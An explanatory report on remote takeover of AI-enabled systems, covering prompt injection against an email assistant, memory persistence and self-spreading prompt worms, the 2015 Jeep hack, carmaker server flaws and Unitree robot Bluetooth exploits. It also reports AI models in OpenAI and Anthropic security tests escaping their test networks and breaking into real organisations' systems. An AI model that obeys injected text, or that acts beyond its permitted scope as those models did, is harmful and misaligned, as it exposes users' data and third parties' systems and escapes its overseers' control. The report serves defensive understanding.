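# Remote takeover of AI-enabled systems: how it spreads, why it is hard to stop, and how to defend against it

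## What remote takeover is and how it works

In a remote takeover, an outsider gains control of an AI-enabled system from a distance, against its operator's will. An AI-enabled system is a machine or program in which a learned model perceives, plans or acts, such as a car with driver assistance, a drone that steers by camera, or a program that answers email. The outsider needs to supply very little, because a takeover gives them the use of what the system already has, such as the car's brakes and steering motor or the email program's mailbox and contact list.

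### What counts as a takeover

In a remote takeover, an outsider decides what the system does. If somebody paints a shape on the road to make a car brake hard, that person briefly controls the car. A car that brakes just as hard for a shadow has malfunctioned, because nobody chose that outcome. The term also excludes misuse by the rightful user. A man who flies his own drone over a prison wall may be committing a crime, but the drone is doing what its operator wants.

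A model that acts on its own is a harder case. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. While trying to solve the test problems, the models found a previously unknown flaw, left the test network and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) counts this as a real intrusion, but finds no prompt injection into the attacking model and no human directing its individual steps. Nobody had taken over OpenAI's models, since no outsider was controlling them.

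This distinction is harder to make from a log file than in principle. An agent may leak a password because it followed instructions in an attacker's text, or because somebody built in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular trigger appears. Matsuoka points out that both can leave the same record of actions, though they need different repairs.

### Two ways in

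The conventional way to take over a system remotely is to exploit a software flaw or use a stolen credential, such as a password or digital key. The attack doesn't have to involve the learned model. For example, someone with a robot's administrator password can control the robot regardless of what its cameras see.

The other way to take over a system is to give its model false input, which the model either follows as an instruction or accepts as accurate data. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows that text as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a CV with hidden text that tells a recruitment system to approve the candidate. A false measurement can redirect a system without containing any instruction. If a drone receives a counterfeit position signal, its software still computes a course to the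 intended destination, but from the wrong starting point.

The two ways combine easily. An injected instruction may cause an assistant to reveal a password, after which the attacker simply logs in.

### An invented example: the letting agency's assistant

Suppose a letting agency installs an assistant to manage its office mailbox. The assistant reads incoming mail, looks up old correspondence, keeps notes on tenants and tradespeople, and sends routine replies without asking anyone.

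An AI-enabled system is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. A language model that can also take actions through tools is an agent. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, makes those actions possible. It selects what the model reads, stores the model's memory, carries out the model's requests to use tools, and supplies the credentials and permissions needed to do so.

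A stranger sends an email that looks like a plumber's question about an unpaid bill. Part of the text is addressed to the assistant and asks for copies of tenants' letters. The harness passes the whole message to the model, the model follows the request, and the assistant sends the letters. The office manager hasn't clicked on anything. Reports often call such an attack "zero-click", but Matsuoka points out that the software must fetch and process the hostile message automatically, and that in some designs a person must still press "send" on the draft.

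How bad this is depends on the assistant's authority, the actions that its permissions and credentials allow it to carry out. This assistant can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone, so bank details are at risk. It has no access to the agency's bank account, so no wording, however clever, will cause it to make a payment. Matsuoka sets out the conditions for a leak triggered in this way as a conjunction:

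S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

Here S is access to a secret, T is the trigger that sets off the behaviour, A is authority to act, E is a permitted path out of the system, and R is someone who can receive and decode the result. The attack works only if all five hold. If the harness blocked mail to unknown addresses, E would fail for the false plumber and the letters would stay where they were, even if the model were completely deceived.

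So far the attack lasts only as long as the email is in the model's context. Suppose the assistant also copies the request into its notes as a standing arrangement with the plumber. The harness will load that note again next week. The attack now has persistence, which means that the attacker's control survives a restart, a new session or the removal of the original source, in this case the email. Installing a better model will not end the attack either, because the harness keeps the note in its memory.

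The email was a carrier, meaning a file, message or device that holds an attack and can pass it on. If the injected text also includes an instruction to copy itself into outgoing replies, every reply becomes another carrier and exposes any recipient who has a similar assistant.

If the attacker later wants the hijacked system to do something else, he needs a command channel, which is a route for sending it new orders. Here the mailbox is that channel, because the assistant reads whatever arrives in it. On a hijacked robot or car, he would usually have to set one up.

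### The confused deputy

The assistant was allowed to read the tenants' letters, and it used that permission on behalf of the false plumber, who had no right to read them. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy. The name comes from an incident that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes as a nearly true story.

It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating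 system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

No part of this arrangement had malfunctioned. Hardy considers and rejects the obvious fixes. A ban on writing to other directories would stop customers from doing legitimate work, and a special check for the billing file would not protect the next sensitive file. In his diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, but no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A customer without access to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler.

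The email assistant has the same problem as the compiler, but it is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends viewing prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare's programmers could find and change the lines of code that served the customer, but a language model has no such lines because it does not reliably separate instructions from data.

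Not all specialists see such a sharp break with the past. In Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*, Andrew Bolster of the software company Synopsys compares these attacks to SQL injection, an old technique where an attacker enters database commands in place of ordinary text. The comparison is fair about the cause, since both attacks get a system to treat data as instructions, but it is misleading if it suggests that a comparable fix exists. The centre's author, whom Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* names as David C, expects no complete fix. He advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of attacks, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

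### Worms, botnets and the reproduction number

The takeover of one mailbox is a local problem unless the attack is a worm, which copies itself from one victim to the next without further work by the attacker. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, distinguishes a worm, which can run independently, from a virus, which adds itself to another program and runs when that program does. A flaw is wormable if it would let one compromised device attack others automatically, even if this has never happened.

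A botnet is a set of hijacked devices that someone controls as a group. A worm is a program that spreads itself from device to device. An attacker can build a botnet with a worm or by breaking into devices separately, and a worm may spread without anyone controlling it.

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the best-known early worm on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security and meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It could enter a computer in four ways: through a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, guessed passwords, or a "trusted hosts" feature that let users move between machines without a password.

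Morris knew that many copies on one machine would slow it down and expose the worm, so he programmed the worm to check for an existing copy before installing itself. He also feared that administrators would fake a positive answer to keep it out, so he had it install another copy on every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often the worm would return to the same machine, and copies piled up until computers stalled. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

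The first reports came in at 9 p.m., according to GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, and by early morning the worm was on thousands of machines. Most sites had removed it by Friday evening, two days after its release. Nobody knows how many computers it reached. The press figure of 6,000 reportedly came from taking an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and applying that share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated between 1,000 and 3,000, and Spafford cites 3,000 to 6,000. Dark Reading was still repeating the one-tenth figure 35 years later.

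Whether a worm keeps spreading depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new victims that one compromised system produces before it is clean again. If R is 2, one victim leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round adds 1,024. If R is below 1, each round is on average smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The expected total, including the first victim, is then 1/(1 − R), or 2.5 victims for an R of 0.6.

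In a laboratory experiment, three researchers built a worm called Morris II, which spread among email assistants much like the letting agency's. Matsuoka reports that in one configuration about one generated message in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant that sends three messages before it is cleaned has an R of 0.6, and one that sends twenty has an R of 4. The tipping point is five messages. This arithmetic assumes that every message reaches a fresh assistant with the same weakness, which would rarely be true of real mailboxes, and an average can also hide groups of systems that keep reinfecting each other. Still, it shows why the speed of cleaning matters as much as the quality of the attack. Many sites cut their connections to stop the 1988 worm, which, GAO notes, made it harder for them to receive the repairs.

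### Four questions about any attack

Understanding a takeover requires knowing how the attacker gets in, what keeps them in control, what the system is allowed to do, and how the attack reaches other systems. Each needs a separate answer, because an attack can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

The Morris worm, for example, got in by four routes and spread extremely well. Its hold on any one machine was weak, because shutting the computer down removed the worm until the machine was reinfected. A worm's access can permit more harm than the worm actually does. A guessed password gave the Morris worm all of the user's authority, but it destroyed no files and revealed no private data. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced version could have erased files or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

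### Grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about takeover varies widely in strength. A laboratory result comes from a system that researchers built or set up for the experiment. Morris II, for example, ran on the researchers' own email clients and used 2,000 emails from Enron employees. A demonstration on a real product shows that the attack works on something people buy or install, though researchers test it only on their own unit or on one whose owner has consented. In a confirmed attack, somebody has compromised real systems outside any experiment, as Morris did, or investigators have verified that an artefact in circulation is malicious. Conjecture is an argument that something could happen, unsupported by observation.

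Matsuoka uses a similar four-level scale, with the rule that grades for the separate parts of an attack do not add up to a grade for the whole. Suppose one team shows that an instruction can survive in an assistant's memory, another that assistants can infect each other, and a third that an agent can delete backups. Each part is then known to be feasible, but nobody has yet observed the whole chain, and the parts' success rates may not hold when they are combined.

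A lack of confirmed attacks is less reassuring than it seems, because victims do not always notice them. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that should have had no Internet access. Matsuoka reports that two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not detected the break-ins.

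## Connected cars: control through the mobile network and the maker's servers

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, each with a job such as braking, steering or locking the doors. They exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN (controller area network) bus. Anyone who can send messages over that wiring can control much of the car. For years, carmakers responded to this concern by saying that an attacker would first have to get inside the car.

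In 2010, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed that forged messages could kill a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics objected that anybody with physical access to a car could cut a cable instead. The next year the researchers attacked a car remotely by three routes, one of them through the telematics unit, which links a car to the mobile network. Their work led to very little change. The University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015) quotes *Wired* magazine's finding that millions of General Motors vehicles remained vulnerable to this privately known attack for nearly five years.

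In July 2015, Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive took control of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. They had bought the Jeep for the demonstration, which changed the industry's response. The year before, they had compared the designs of many cars and found that the Jeep combined many wireless ways in with a simple internal network and many features that let software move the car.

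### From the mobile network to the steering

Valasek and Miller got into the Jeep through Uconnect, its touch-screen entertainment unit, which had its own connection to the mobile operator Sprint. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes a service that let programs inside the unit exchange messages. The service also accepted outside connections without a password. The two men expected Sprint to block traffic between its customers' devices and bought small home transmitters to get around this, but they didn't need them. Valasek could reach the Jeep in St Louis from Pittsburgh, as long as he was also on Sprint's network.

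Running their own software on the unit was "trivial", because the service included a function for running commands. They could now track the car, set the fan and the radio volume, and put a picture of themselves on the screen. They could not yet control the brakes, because the unit's main chip could not send CAN messages. A second chip could, and the main chip was able to replace that chip's firmware (its built-in software) because updates were normally installed that way. The pair installed a modified version that passed on their messages. The entertainment unit was connected to both of the Jeep's CAN buses, including the one that served the steering, brakes and transmission, so no barrier remained.

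An attacker's replacement firmware stays installed when the driver switches off the ignition. However, the car received a new network address at each restart, so an attacker would have had to find the car again.

Driver assistance gave attackers a way to control the steering, although none of these steps involved deceiving a learned model. A car that can park itself or keep itself in lane needs a steering motor that responds to commands sent over the CAN bus. Valasek and Miller point out that attackers could not control the steering in older cars without such features.

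### Why the controllers accepted forged messages

A CAN message has a label for its subject, such as engine speed or steering force, followed by the data, but no proof of who sent it. Every unit on the bus can read every message, and a unit that takes steering orders acts on any message with the right label and format. The system's designers assumed that only the car's own parts would ever be connected.

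Some of the Jeep's messages also carried a counter and a checksum. The sender calculates the checksum from the rest of the message so that the receiver can detect transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can calculate a correct checksum for a false message. Valasek and Miller recovered the formula from the parking module's software, and it worked for every message of interest that had a one-byte checksum. Proving where a message came from would have required a secret key that the entertainment unit did not hold.

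When an attacker forges a message, the real module still sends its own, and cars handled the conflict differently. In earlier experiments on a 2010 Toyota Prius, the brake controller followed whichever version arrived more often, so the researchers only had to send theirs faster. The Jeep's controller detected the conflict and switched off collision prevention. To turn the steering wheel, the researchers first had to take the real parking module offline, which they did with the kind of diagnostic message a mechanic's equipment sends during a repair.

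### What they controlled, and at what speed

Most of the Jeep's control units ignored diagnostic messages once the car was moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour, which protected the driver from the worst effects at normal speeds. Below that speed, Valasek and Miller could turn the wheel, interfere with the engine and disable the brakes while the car was moving. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, judged that the vehicles' safety systems mitigated this type of attack but did not completely prevent it.

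The two researchers remotely disabled the Jeep's transmission at full speed while a reporter for *Wired* was driving it on an interstate highway. Schneier (2015), in *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving*, quotes the reporter's account of narrowly avoiding a lorry, rolling down an exit ramp and restoring the transmission by turning the ignition off and on. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that the researchers later shut down the brakes and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

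A year later Miller and Valasek got around the speed check. They could jerk the steering wheel through 180 degrees while the car was moving, apply the parking brake and tamper with the cruise control. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) notes, however, that they used the same model of Jeep without the 2015 security update. Fiat Chrysler, Jeep's parent company, argued that its fixes prevented this from being done remotely, and the researchers disagreed.

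### How many cars, and could they infect each other?

Valasek and Miller searched Sprint's network for cars with the open service and found 2,695 in one session, 21 of them more than once. They did not break into these cars, so they could not be certain that all were vulnerable. To estimate the total they borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. If a second catch contains few animals from the first, the population must be large. With n cars found and m repeats, their version of the formula gives

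N ≈ (n − 1)² / (m − 2) = 2,694² / 19 ≈ 382,000

with a margin of about 89,000 either way. The recall eventually covered 1.4 million vehicles, and the researchers conceded that their figure was "a bit low". The method assumes that every car is equally likely to turn up. Cars that spend all day on the road turn up repeatedly and make the population look smaller than it is, which may account for part of the gap.

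A worm could have used the same search, because any Sprint device in the country could reach any other and the attack needed no action from a driver. Valasek and Miller reasoned that a hijacked car could look for other vulnerable cars and attack them. They called the idea "really interesting and scary" and asked readers not to try it, and they did not build such a worm themselves. They had carried out the full attack, from the mobile network to the brakes, only on the Jeep, and nobody has shown that the same modified firmware would have worked in a Ram pickup or a Dodge Viper. A worm that tracked cars and took over their radios would have spread more easily than one that controlled their steering.

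### Days for the network, two years for the cars

The researchers told Fiat Chrysler about the open service in October 2014, the route to the CAN bus in March 2015 and the access through the mobile network in May. The company released a software update on 16 July, five days before *Wired* published its article.

Sprint then blocked the connection inside its own network, as CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) confirms. Fiat Chrysler dates the block to 22 July in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), while Valasek and Miller date it to 24 July. Either way, Sprint acted within three days of the article, and owners didn't have to do anything. A car-to-car worm would have immediately lost its long-distance route, and its reproduction number would have fallen close to zero.

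*NHTSA Recall #15V461000*, a summary of the recall, warns that the block may not have covered every vehicle. The block also did nothing to stop attacks from close by, over the car's own Wi-Fi. Fiat Chrysler said these attacks had a range of about 30 metres and threatened only the roughly 3% of owners who paid for the hotspot, which would be about 42,000 vehicles.

Repairing the cars took far longer. The company launched a recall on 23 July and posted owners a USB stick with new software that stopped the car from accepting incoming connections. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows that the company had dealt with 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, by late October 2015, 80% a year after the recall began, and 98.6% by July 2017 (1,397,612 of 1,416,832). According to *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, the regulator also opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked and whether other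 vehicles had similar units, and Fiat Chrysler widened the recall in August 2015.

Fiat Chrysler said in its filing that exploiting the flaw required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. That describes the research fairly well, since the two men had spent months with their own Jeep, but it is misleading about the attack, which could reach a car the attacker had never seen.

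### One server, many cars

Most carmakers now let owners lock, find or start a car from a phone. The phone sends the request to the maker's server, which sends a command to the car. An attacker who can make the server issue commands doesn't need forged CAN messages or a worm, because the server already has a trusted connection to every customer's car.

Security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues have repeatedly found such flaws. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* lists Kia, Honda, Infiniti, Nissan and Acura as makers whose cars an outsider could locate, unlock and start with only the vehicle identification number. In June 2024 his group found new flaws at Kia. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that an attacker now needed only a licence plate and about 30 seconds to take control, even if the owner had no active subscription. The attacker could also become an invisible second user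 of the car. Kia fixed the problem in mid-August, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*.

The attacker's control varied by model. On most recent Kias he could find the car, lock and unlock it, start and stop it, and use the horn and lights. On some models he could also see through the cameras, while many from 2018 to 2020 revealed only their location or nothing. The Drive, a motoring site, reports that the flaw gave no access to the brakes, the steering or the immobiliser, which prevents an engine from starting without its key.

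Subaru's weak point was a website for its staff. Curry tested the customer app with his mother's 2023 Impreza but could not break into it. He and Shubham Shah then found an administration portal for Starlink, Subaru's connected-car service. Curry explains in *Hacking Subaru* that anyone who knew an employee's email address could set a new password for that employee's account. The second login check ran only in the visitor's browser, so the server did not enforce it.

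The employee's account gave Curry access to almost every connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan. With a surname and postcode, or a licence plate, he could start, stop, lock, unlock or locate a car and download a year of its movements, accurate to within five metres. He retrieved 1,600 positions for his mother's car. With a friend's permission, he added himself to her account and unlocked her car remotely. He does not list steering or braking among the functions, or claim that the stop command works on a moving car.

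These flaws therefore exposed far more cars than the Jeep attack did, but gave an attacker far less control over each one. They are more useful to a thief or a stalker than to someone who wants to cause a crash. They were also much easier to repair. Subaru fixed its flaw for all its cars at once, about 16 hours after Curry's report, without sending anybody a USB stick. If a maker's server could also steer its cars, 16 hours would be long enough for an attacker to cause crashes.

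### Driverless taxis and the people who advise them

A driverless taxi needs a link to its operator because it sometimes meets a situation its software can't resolve. In February 2026 Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer of Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, told a US Senate committee that some of the workers who help its cars in these situations are in the Philippines. Il Messaggero's *Waymo deve ammettere* quotes his assurance that they assist the vehicle and do not drive it remotely. Auto.cz's *Jsou robotaxi podvod?* reports that when a car requests help, a worker watches its outside cameras live and may indicate a lane or suggest a route, which the car's software weighs along with everything else it detects.

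Senator Ed Markey objected that information reaching the workers could be out of date and that the arrangement could create enormous cybersecurity risks. If Waymo's description is accurate, an outsider who seized this link could mislead a taxi about where to go but could not steer it directly. Such false input would still be a form of takeover, and could strand a car or send it down a closed road. Nobody has publicly tested how much bad advice the software would reject.

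Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president for vehicle engineering, told the same hearing that the controls for moving, stopping and steering sit in an innermost layer that nobody can access from outside the car. But t3n's *Tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla's staff can control its robotaxis remotely to get them out of awkward situations. Both accounts can be true only if something in the car checks remote orders before passing them to that layer. An attacker would then concentrate on that check, and outsiders can tell little about how strong it is from Tesla's public statements.

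In September 2026 Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin, Texas. In *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (林, 2026), Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says that hacking is the biggest risk of such vehicles, although she also thinks that well-supported self-driving cars could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers. She has in mind malicious software that forces cars to stop until engineers have cleaned their systems. This is conjecture, but the missing controls matter. When the reporter in the Jeep lost his transmission, he could still steer toward the exit ramp, which a passenger in a Cybercab could not do.

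### Has anyone done it maliciously?

As of October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a malicious mass takeover of moving cars, or of an outsider taking control of a driverless taxi on the road. Researchers carried out all of the Jeep, Kia and Subaru takeovers.

The assurances that nobody has maliciously exploited these flaws come largely from the makers. Fiat Chrysler said in 2015 that there had not been "a single real world incident" of an unauthorised remote hack of its vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4 million Dodge, Jeep, Ram vehicles over hacking concerns*. Kia told Curry's group the same about its flaw, and Curry writes that Subaru's was never exploited maliciously either. The claim is fairly strong for brakes and steering, because a crash caused by hackers would be hard to overlook. It is weaker for uses that are harder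 to notice, such as tracking. Curry notes that a car company's employee in Texas can look up a customer in California without raising an alarm, because that is part of the job. When he unlocked his friend's Subaru, she received no text, email or other notification.

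## Unitree robots: a Bluetooth flaw that could pass from robot to robot

Hijacked Jeeps could in theory have attacked each other over the mobile network they shared. A hijacked robot made by the Chinese company Unitree could attack other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range, without any mobile network.

Unitree makes humanoids and four-legged robots, usually called robot dogs. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) cites a robotics engineer's estimate that about 80% of the company's robot dogs went into research, education and consumer use in 2024. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, have begun testing one.

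On 20 September 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that gives an outsider full control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. To IEEE Spectrum's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025).

### A Wi-Fi password that the robot ran as a command

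To connect a new robot to Wi-Fi, the owner's phone sends it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. UniPwn exploits this set-up service. The technology site Hackaday identifies three main weaknesses in the service.

The robot accepted only encrypted messages, but Unitree had put the same encryption key in every robot, and Makris had published that key in July. The robot checked that the sender was authorised by looking for a fixed word, which was also the same in every robot, so anyone with the key could pass. It then pasted the network name and password into a system command without checking them. If the sender supplied a command in place of a password, the robot ran it as root, the account with unlimited rights over a computer.

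The flaw's official severity score of 7.3 out of 10 is based on the assumption that an attacker already has some access to the robot. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, calls that assumption "somewhat misleading" because an attacker can get past the login easily.

As in prompt injection, the system treated data as an instruction. But programmers know how to fix this flaw. They can make the software treat everything in the password field as plain text.

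### One key for the whole product line

A manufacturer can't rely on a key staying secret once it is inside products that anyone can buy. A researcher can extract the key by taking one robot apart or studying its phone app. Unitree's robots all shared the same key, so extracting it once gave access to all of them. If each robot had had its own key, extracting one would have given access only to that robot. Replacing a shared key is slow, because each robot stays vulnerable until its owner installs an update.

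The robots also shared the faulty code. According to MITRE's (2025) entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same original code. AHA! names tested versions only for the Go2 and G1, so the claim that the B2 and H1 are vulnerable may rest largely on that common origin.

A separate study of the Go2, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025), also found the built-in key and the predictable login check. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) describes the same way to break into the G1, but it is weaker as independent confirmation because two of its three authors had discovered UniPwn.

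Giving each device its own key does not protect them if a server lets every key control every device. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a researcher known as tokay0 found this problem in Shark robot vacuums. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, but a certificate taken from one could be used to send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought. In 24 hours he also saw about 674,000 serial numbers that gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature. That many machines might have been within reach, but the count does not show that anyone had hijacked them. Shark's maker fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026.

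### Robots that have to meet

Bluetooth's short range slows a worm down. The Jeep attack worked across the United States, whereas a UniPwn attacker has to be near the target or already control a robot that is. But no mobile operator carries the connection between two robots, so none can block it as Sprint did for the Jeeps.

The attack can also spread when robots move. AHA! describes an attacker taking over a robot sent into a hostage situation, then walking it towards other vulnerable robots and hijacking each one as it comes within range. People also take robots to trade fairs, classrooms and repair shops.

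How far an infection spreads depends on how often robots meet and how quickly their owners clean them. As a simple model,

R = c × p × D

Here R is the reproduction number, c is the number of new vulnerable robots that a hijacked one meets per day, p is the chance that a meeting leads to a takeover, and D is the number of days before the owner cleans and patches the robot. As an invented example, suppose a hijacked robot meets a new one every two days and half of these meetings lead to a takeover. The outbreak then grows if owners take more than four days to clean a robot, because R is above 1. If they take ten days, R is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5. If they take three days, R is 0.75, and the outbreak ends after reaching an average of four robots, including the first.

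Real robots would not mix so evenly. A laboratory might keep six in one room, where a hijacked robot could soon infect the other five. After that, the infection could spread further only when a robot left the laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each laboratory sends a robot to another laboratory twice a year, and that every visit by an infected robot passes the infection on. An infected laboratory would then infect an average of 2 × 1/12, or about 0.17, others if staff cleaned all six robots after a month, and two if nobody noticed for a year.

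A proximity worm can therefore spread slowly and still succeed if it stays hidden. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could plant a program in a robot's start-up routine that sends out data and blocks the installation of new firmware without the owner's knowledge. Such a program would make D much longer.

### UniBLEed: separate keys and a careless key service

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, his findings on the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to gain root access, one over a network connection and the other starting over Bluetooth.

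Unitree had improved its defences since UniPwn. The Bluetooth service now required a key specific to each robot. Any nearby device could request this key from the robot, but received it in encrypted form, and only Unitree's servers could decrypt it. The phone app sent the encrypted key to the servers, which returned the decrypted key. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), the servers checked whether the person asking had a Unitree account, which was free, but not whether the robot belonged to that account.

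With the key, Laflamme could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join a network he controlled. He then used further programming errors to get root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws, which affect firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, on four robots. The last G1 version that AHA! lists as affected by UniPwn is 1.4.4, which suggests that Unitree fixed that older flaw on the G1 around then.

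An attacker using this method needed Unitree's servers to unlock a key for each new victim, so the company could interrupt the spread without changing the robots themselves. In July 2026 it began checking ownership before releasing a key, and Laflamme says this breaks his attack as he demonstrated it. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier. Unitree could not have stopped UniPwn this way, because UniPwn relied on a single key that was already public.

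### Two robots in one room

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn wormable, but their published proof of concept only rebooted a robot. Laflamme showed that a hijacked G1 could automatically attack another G1 within Bluetooth range. He tested this on two robots in the same room.

Researchers from the security company Darknavy have also demonstrated an attack that passes between robots. They hijacked a commercial humanoid with spoken commands, then used it to pass the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that was offline. They took over the second robot within minutes, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the robot-to-robot demonstrations took place at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai.

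Both tests used real products, so they are stronger evidence than an argument from the code, but each covers only a single step from one robot to the next. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeats the claim that UniBLEed can continue from robot to robot "indefinitely". A test on two machines cannot show this, because a third robot might have different firmware or be switched off.

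There appears to be no confirmed outbreak among robots outside a test. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* calls one unlikely because spread depends on how close the robots are, how their owners configure them and how fast the maker patches them. It still warns owners not to dismiss the threat. In September 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated UniPwn's technical impact as total but called the flaw "not automatable", which seems to conflict with describing it as "wormable". The need to get physically close may explain the rating, but the catalogue entry gives no reason.

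### Unitree's response and the state of the repairs

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. In July the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to AHA!, and then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) also reports this announcement. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates had not removed the flaw.

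It is less clear what has happened to the robot dogs since. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by the YouTuber Benn Jordan that includes a command run through the Wi-Fi password, the same kind of weakness as UniPwn. But a dog that had never been updated would also behave this way.

Laflamme had a much better experience with Unitree, which had set up a security department in the second half of 2025. He called its cooperation on UniBLEed close to ideal. Unitree repaired the key service about two months after his report and paid him $5,000 for the two attacks. Fixing the robots themselves took longer. Laflamme told Modern Robotics & A.I. that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked it himself. Nobody seems to have confirmed whether UniBLEed affects models other than the G1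 EDU.

Even a G1 with that update may have other weaknesses. Darknavy's researchers found that the radio link to the G1's handheld controller had no encryption and very weak authentication, and they used these flaws to control a robot without its pairing password. Unitree told them that only the next generation of hardware could fix this, according to heise's *39C3*. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, also warns that outsiders can obtain the key material protecting Unitree's firmware updates, which could let them alter an update that a robot would still trust. The flaw affected every current Unitree model when the advisory appeared in February 2026, though there was no publicly documented way to insert a false update into the normal update process.

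Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot-security company Alias Robotics, advised owners in 2025 to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. He added, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

### Motors, cameras and the part played by the model

The computer that Laflamme took over controls the G1's motors, camera and speaker. He writes that an attacker could watch and listen through the robot, make it speak, change how it moves and turn off its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), so it could injure someone by walking into them. An emergency stop would help only if it worked independently of the hijacked computer.

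Qiao describes a Darknavy researcher taking over a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute of work, a light on the robot's head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

UniPwn and UniBLEed would both work on a robot with no learned models, because neither requires the attacker to deceive one. Laflamme's network attack began in the G1's chatbot service, but it exploited the way the service saved uploaded files and did not require the chatbot's model to process any input or follow any instructions. However, Laflamme says an attacker with root access could replace the robot's image-recognition models or add backdoors to them.

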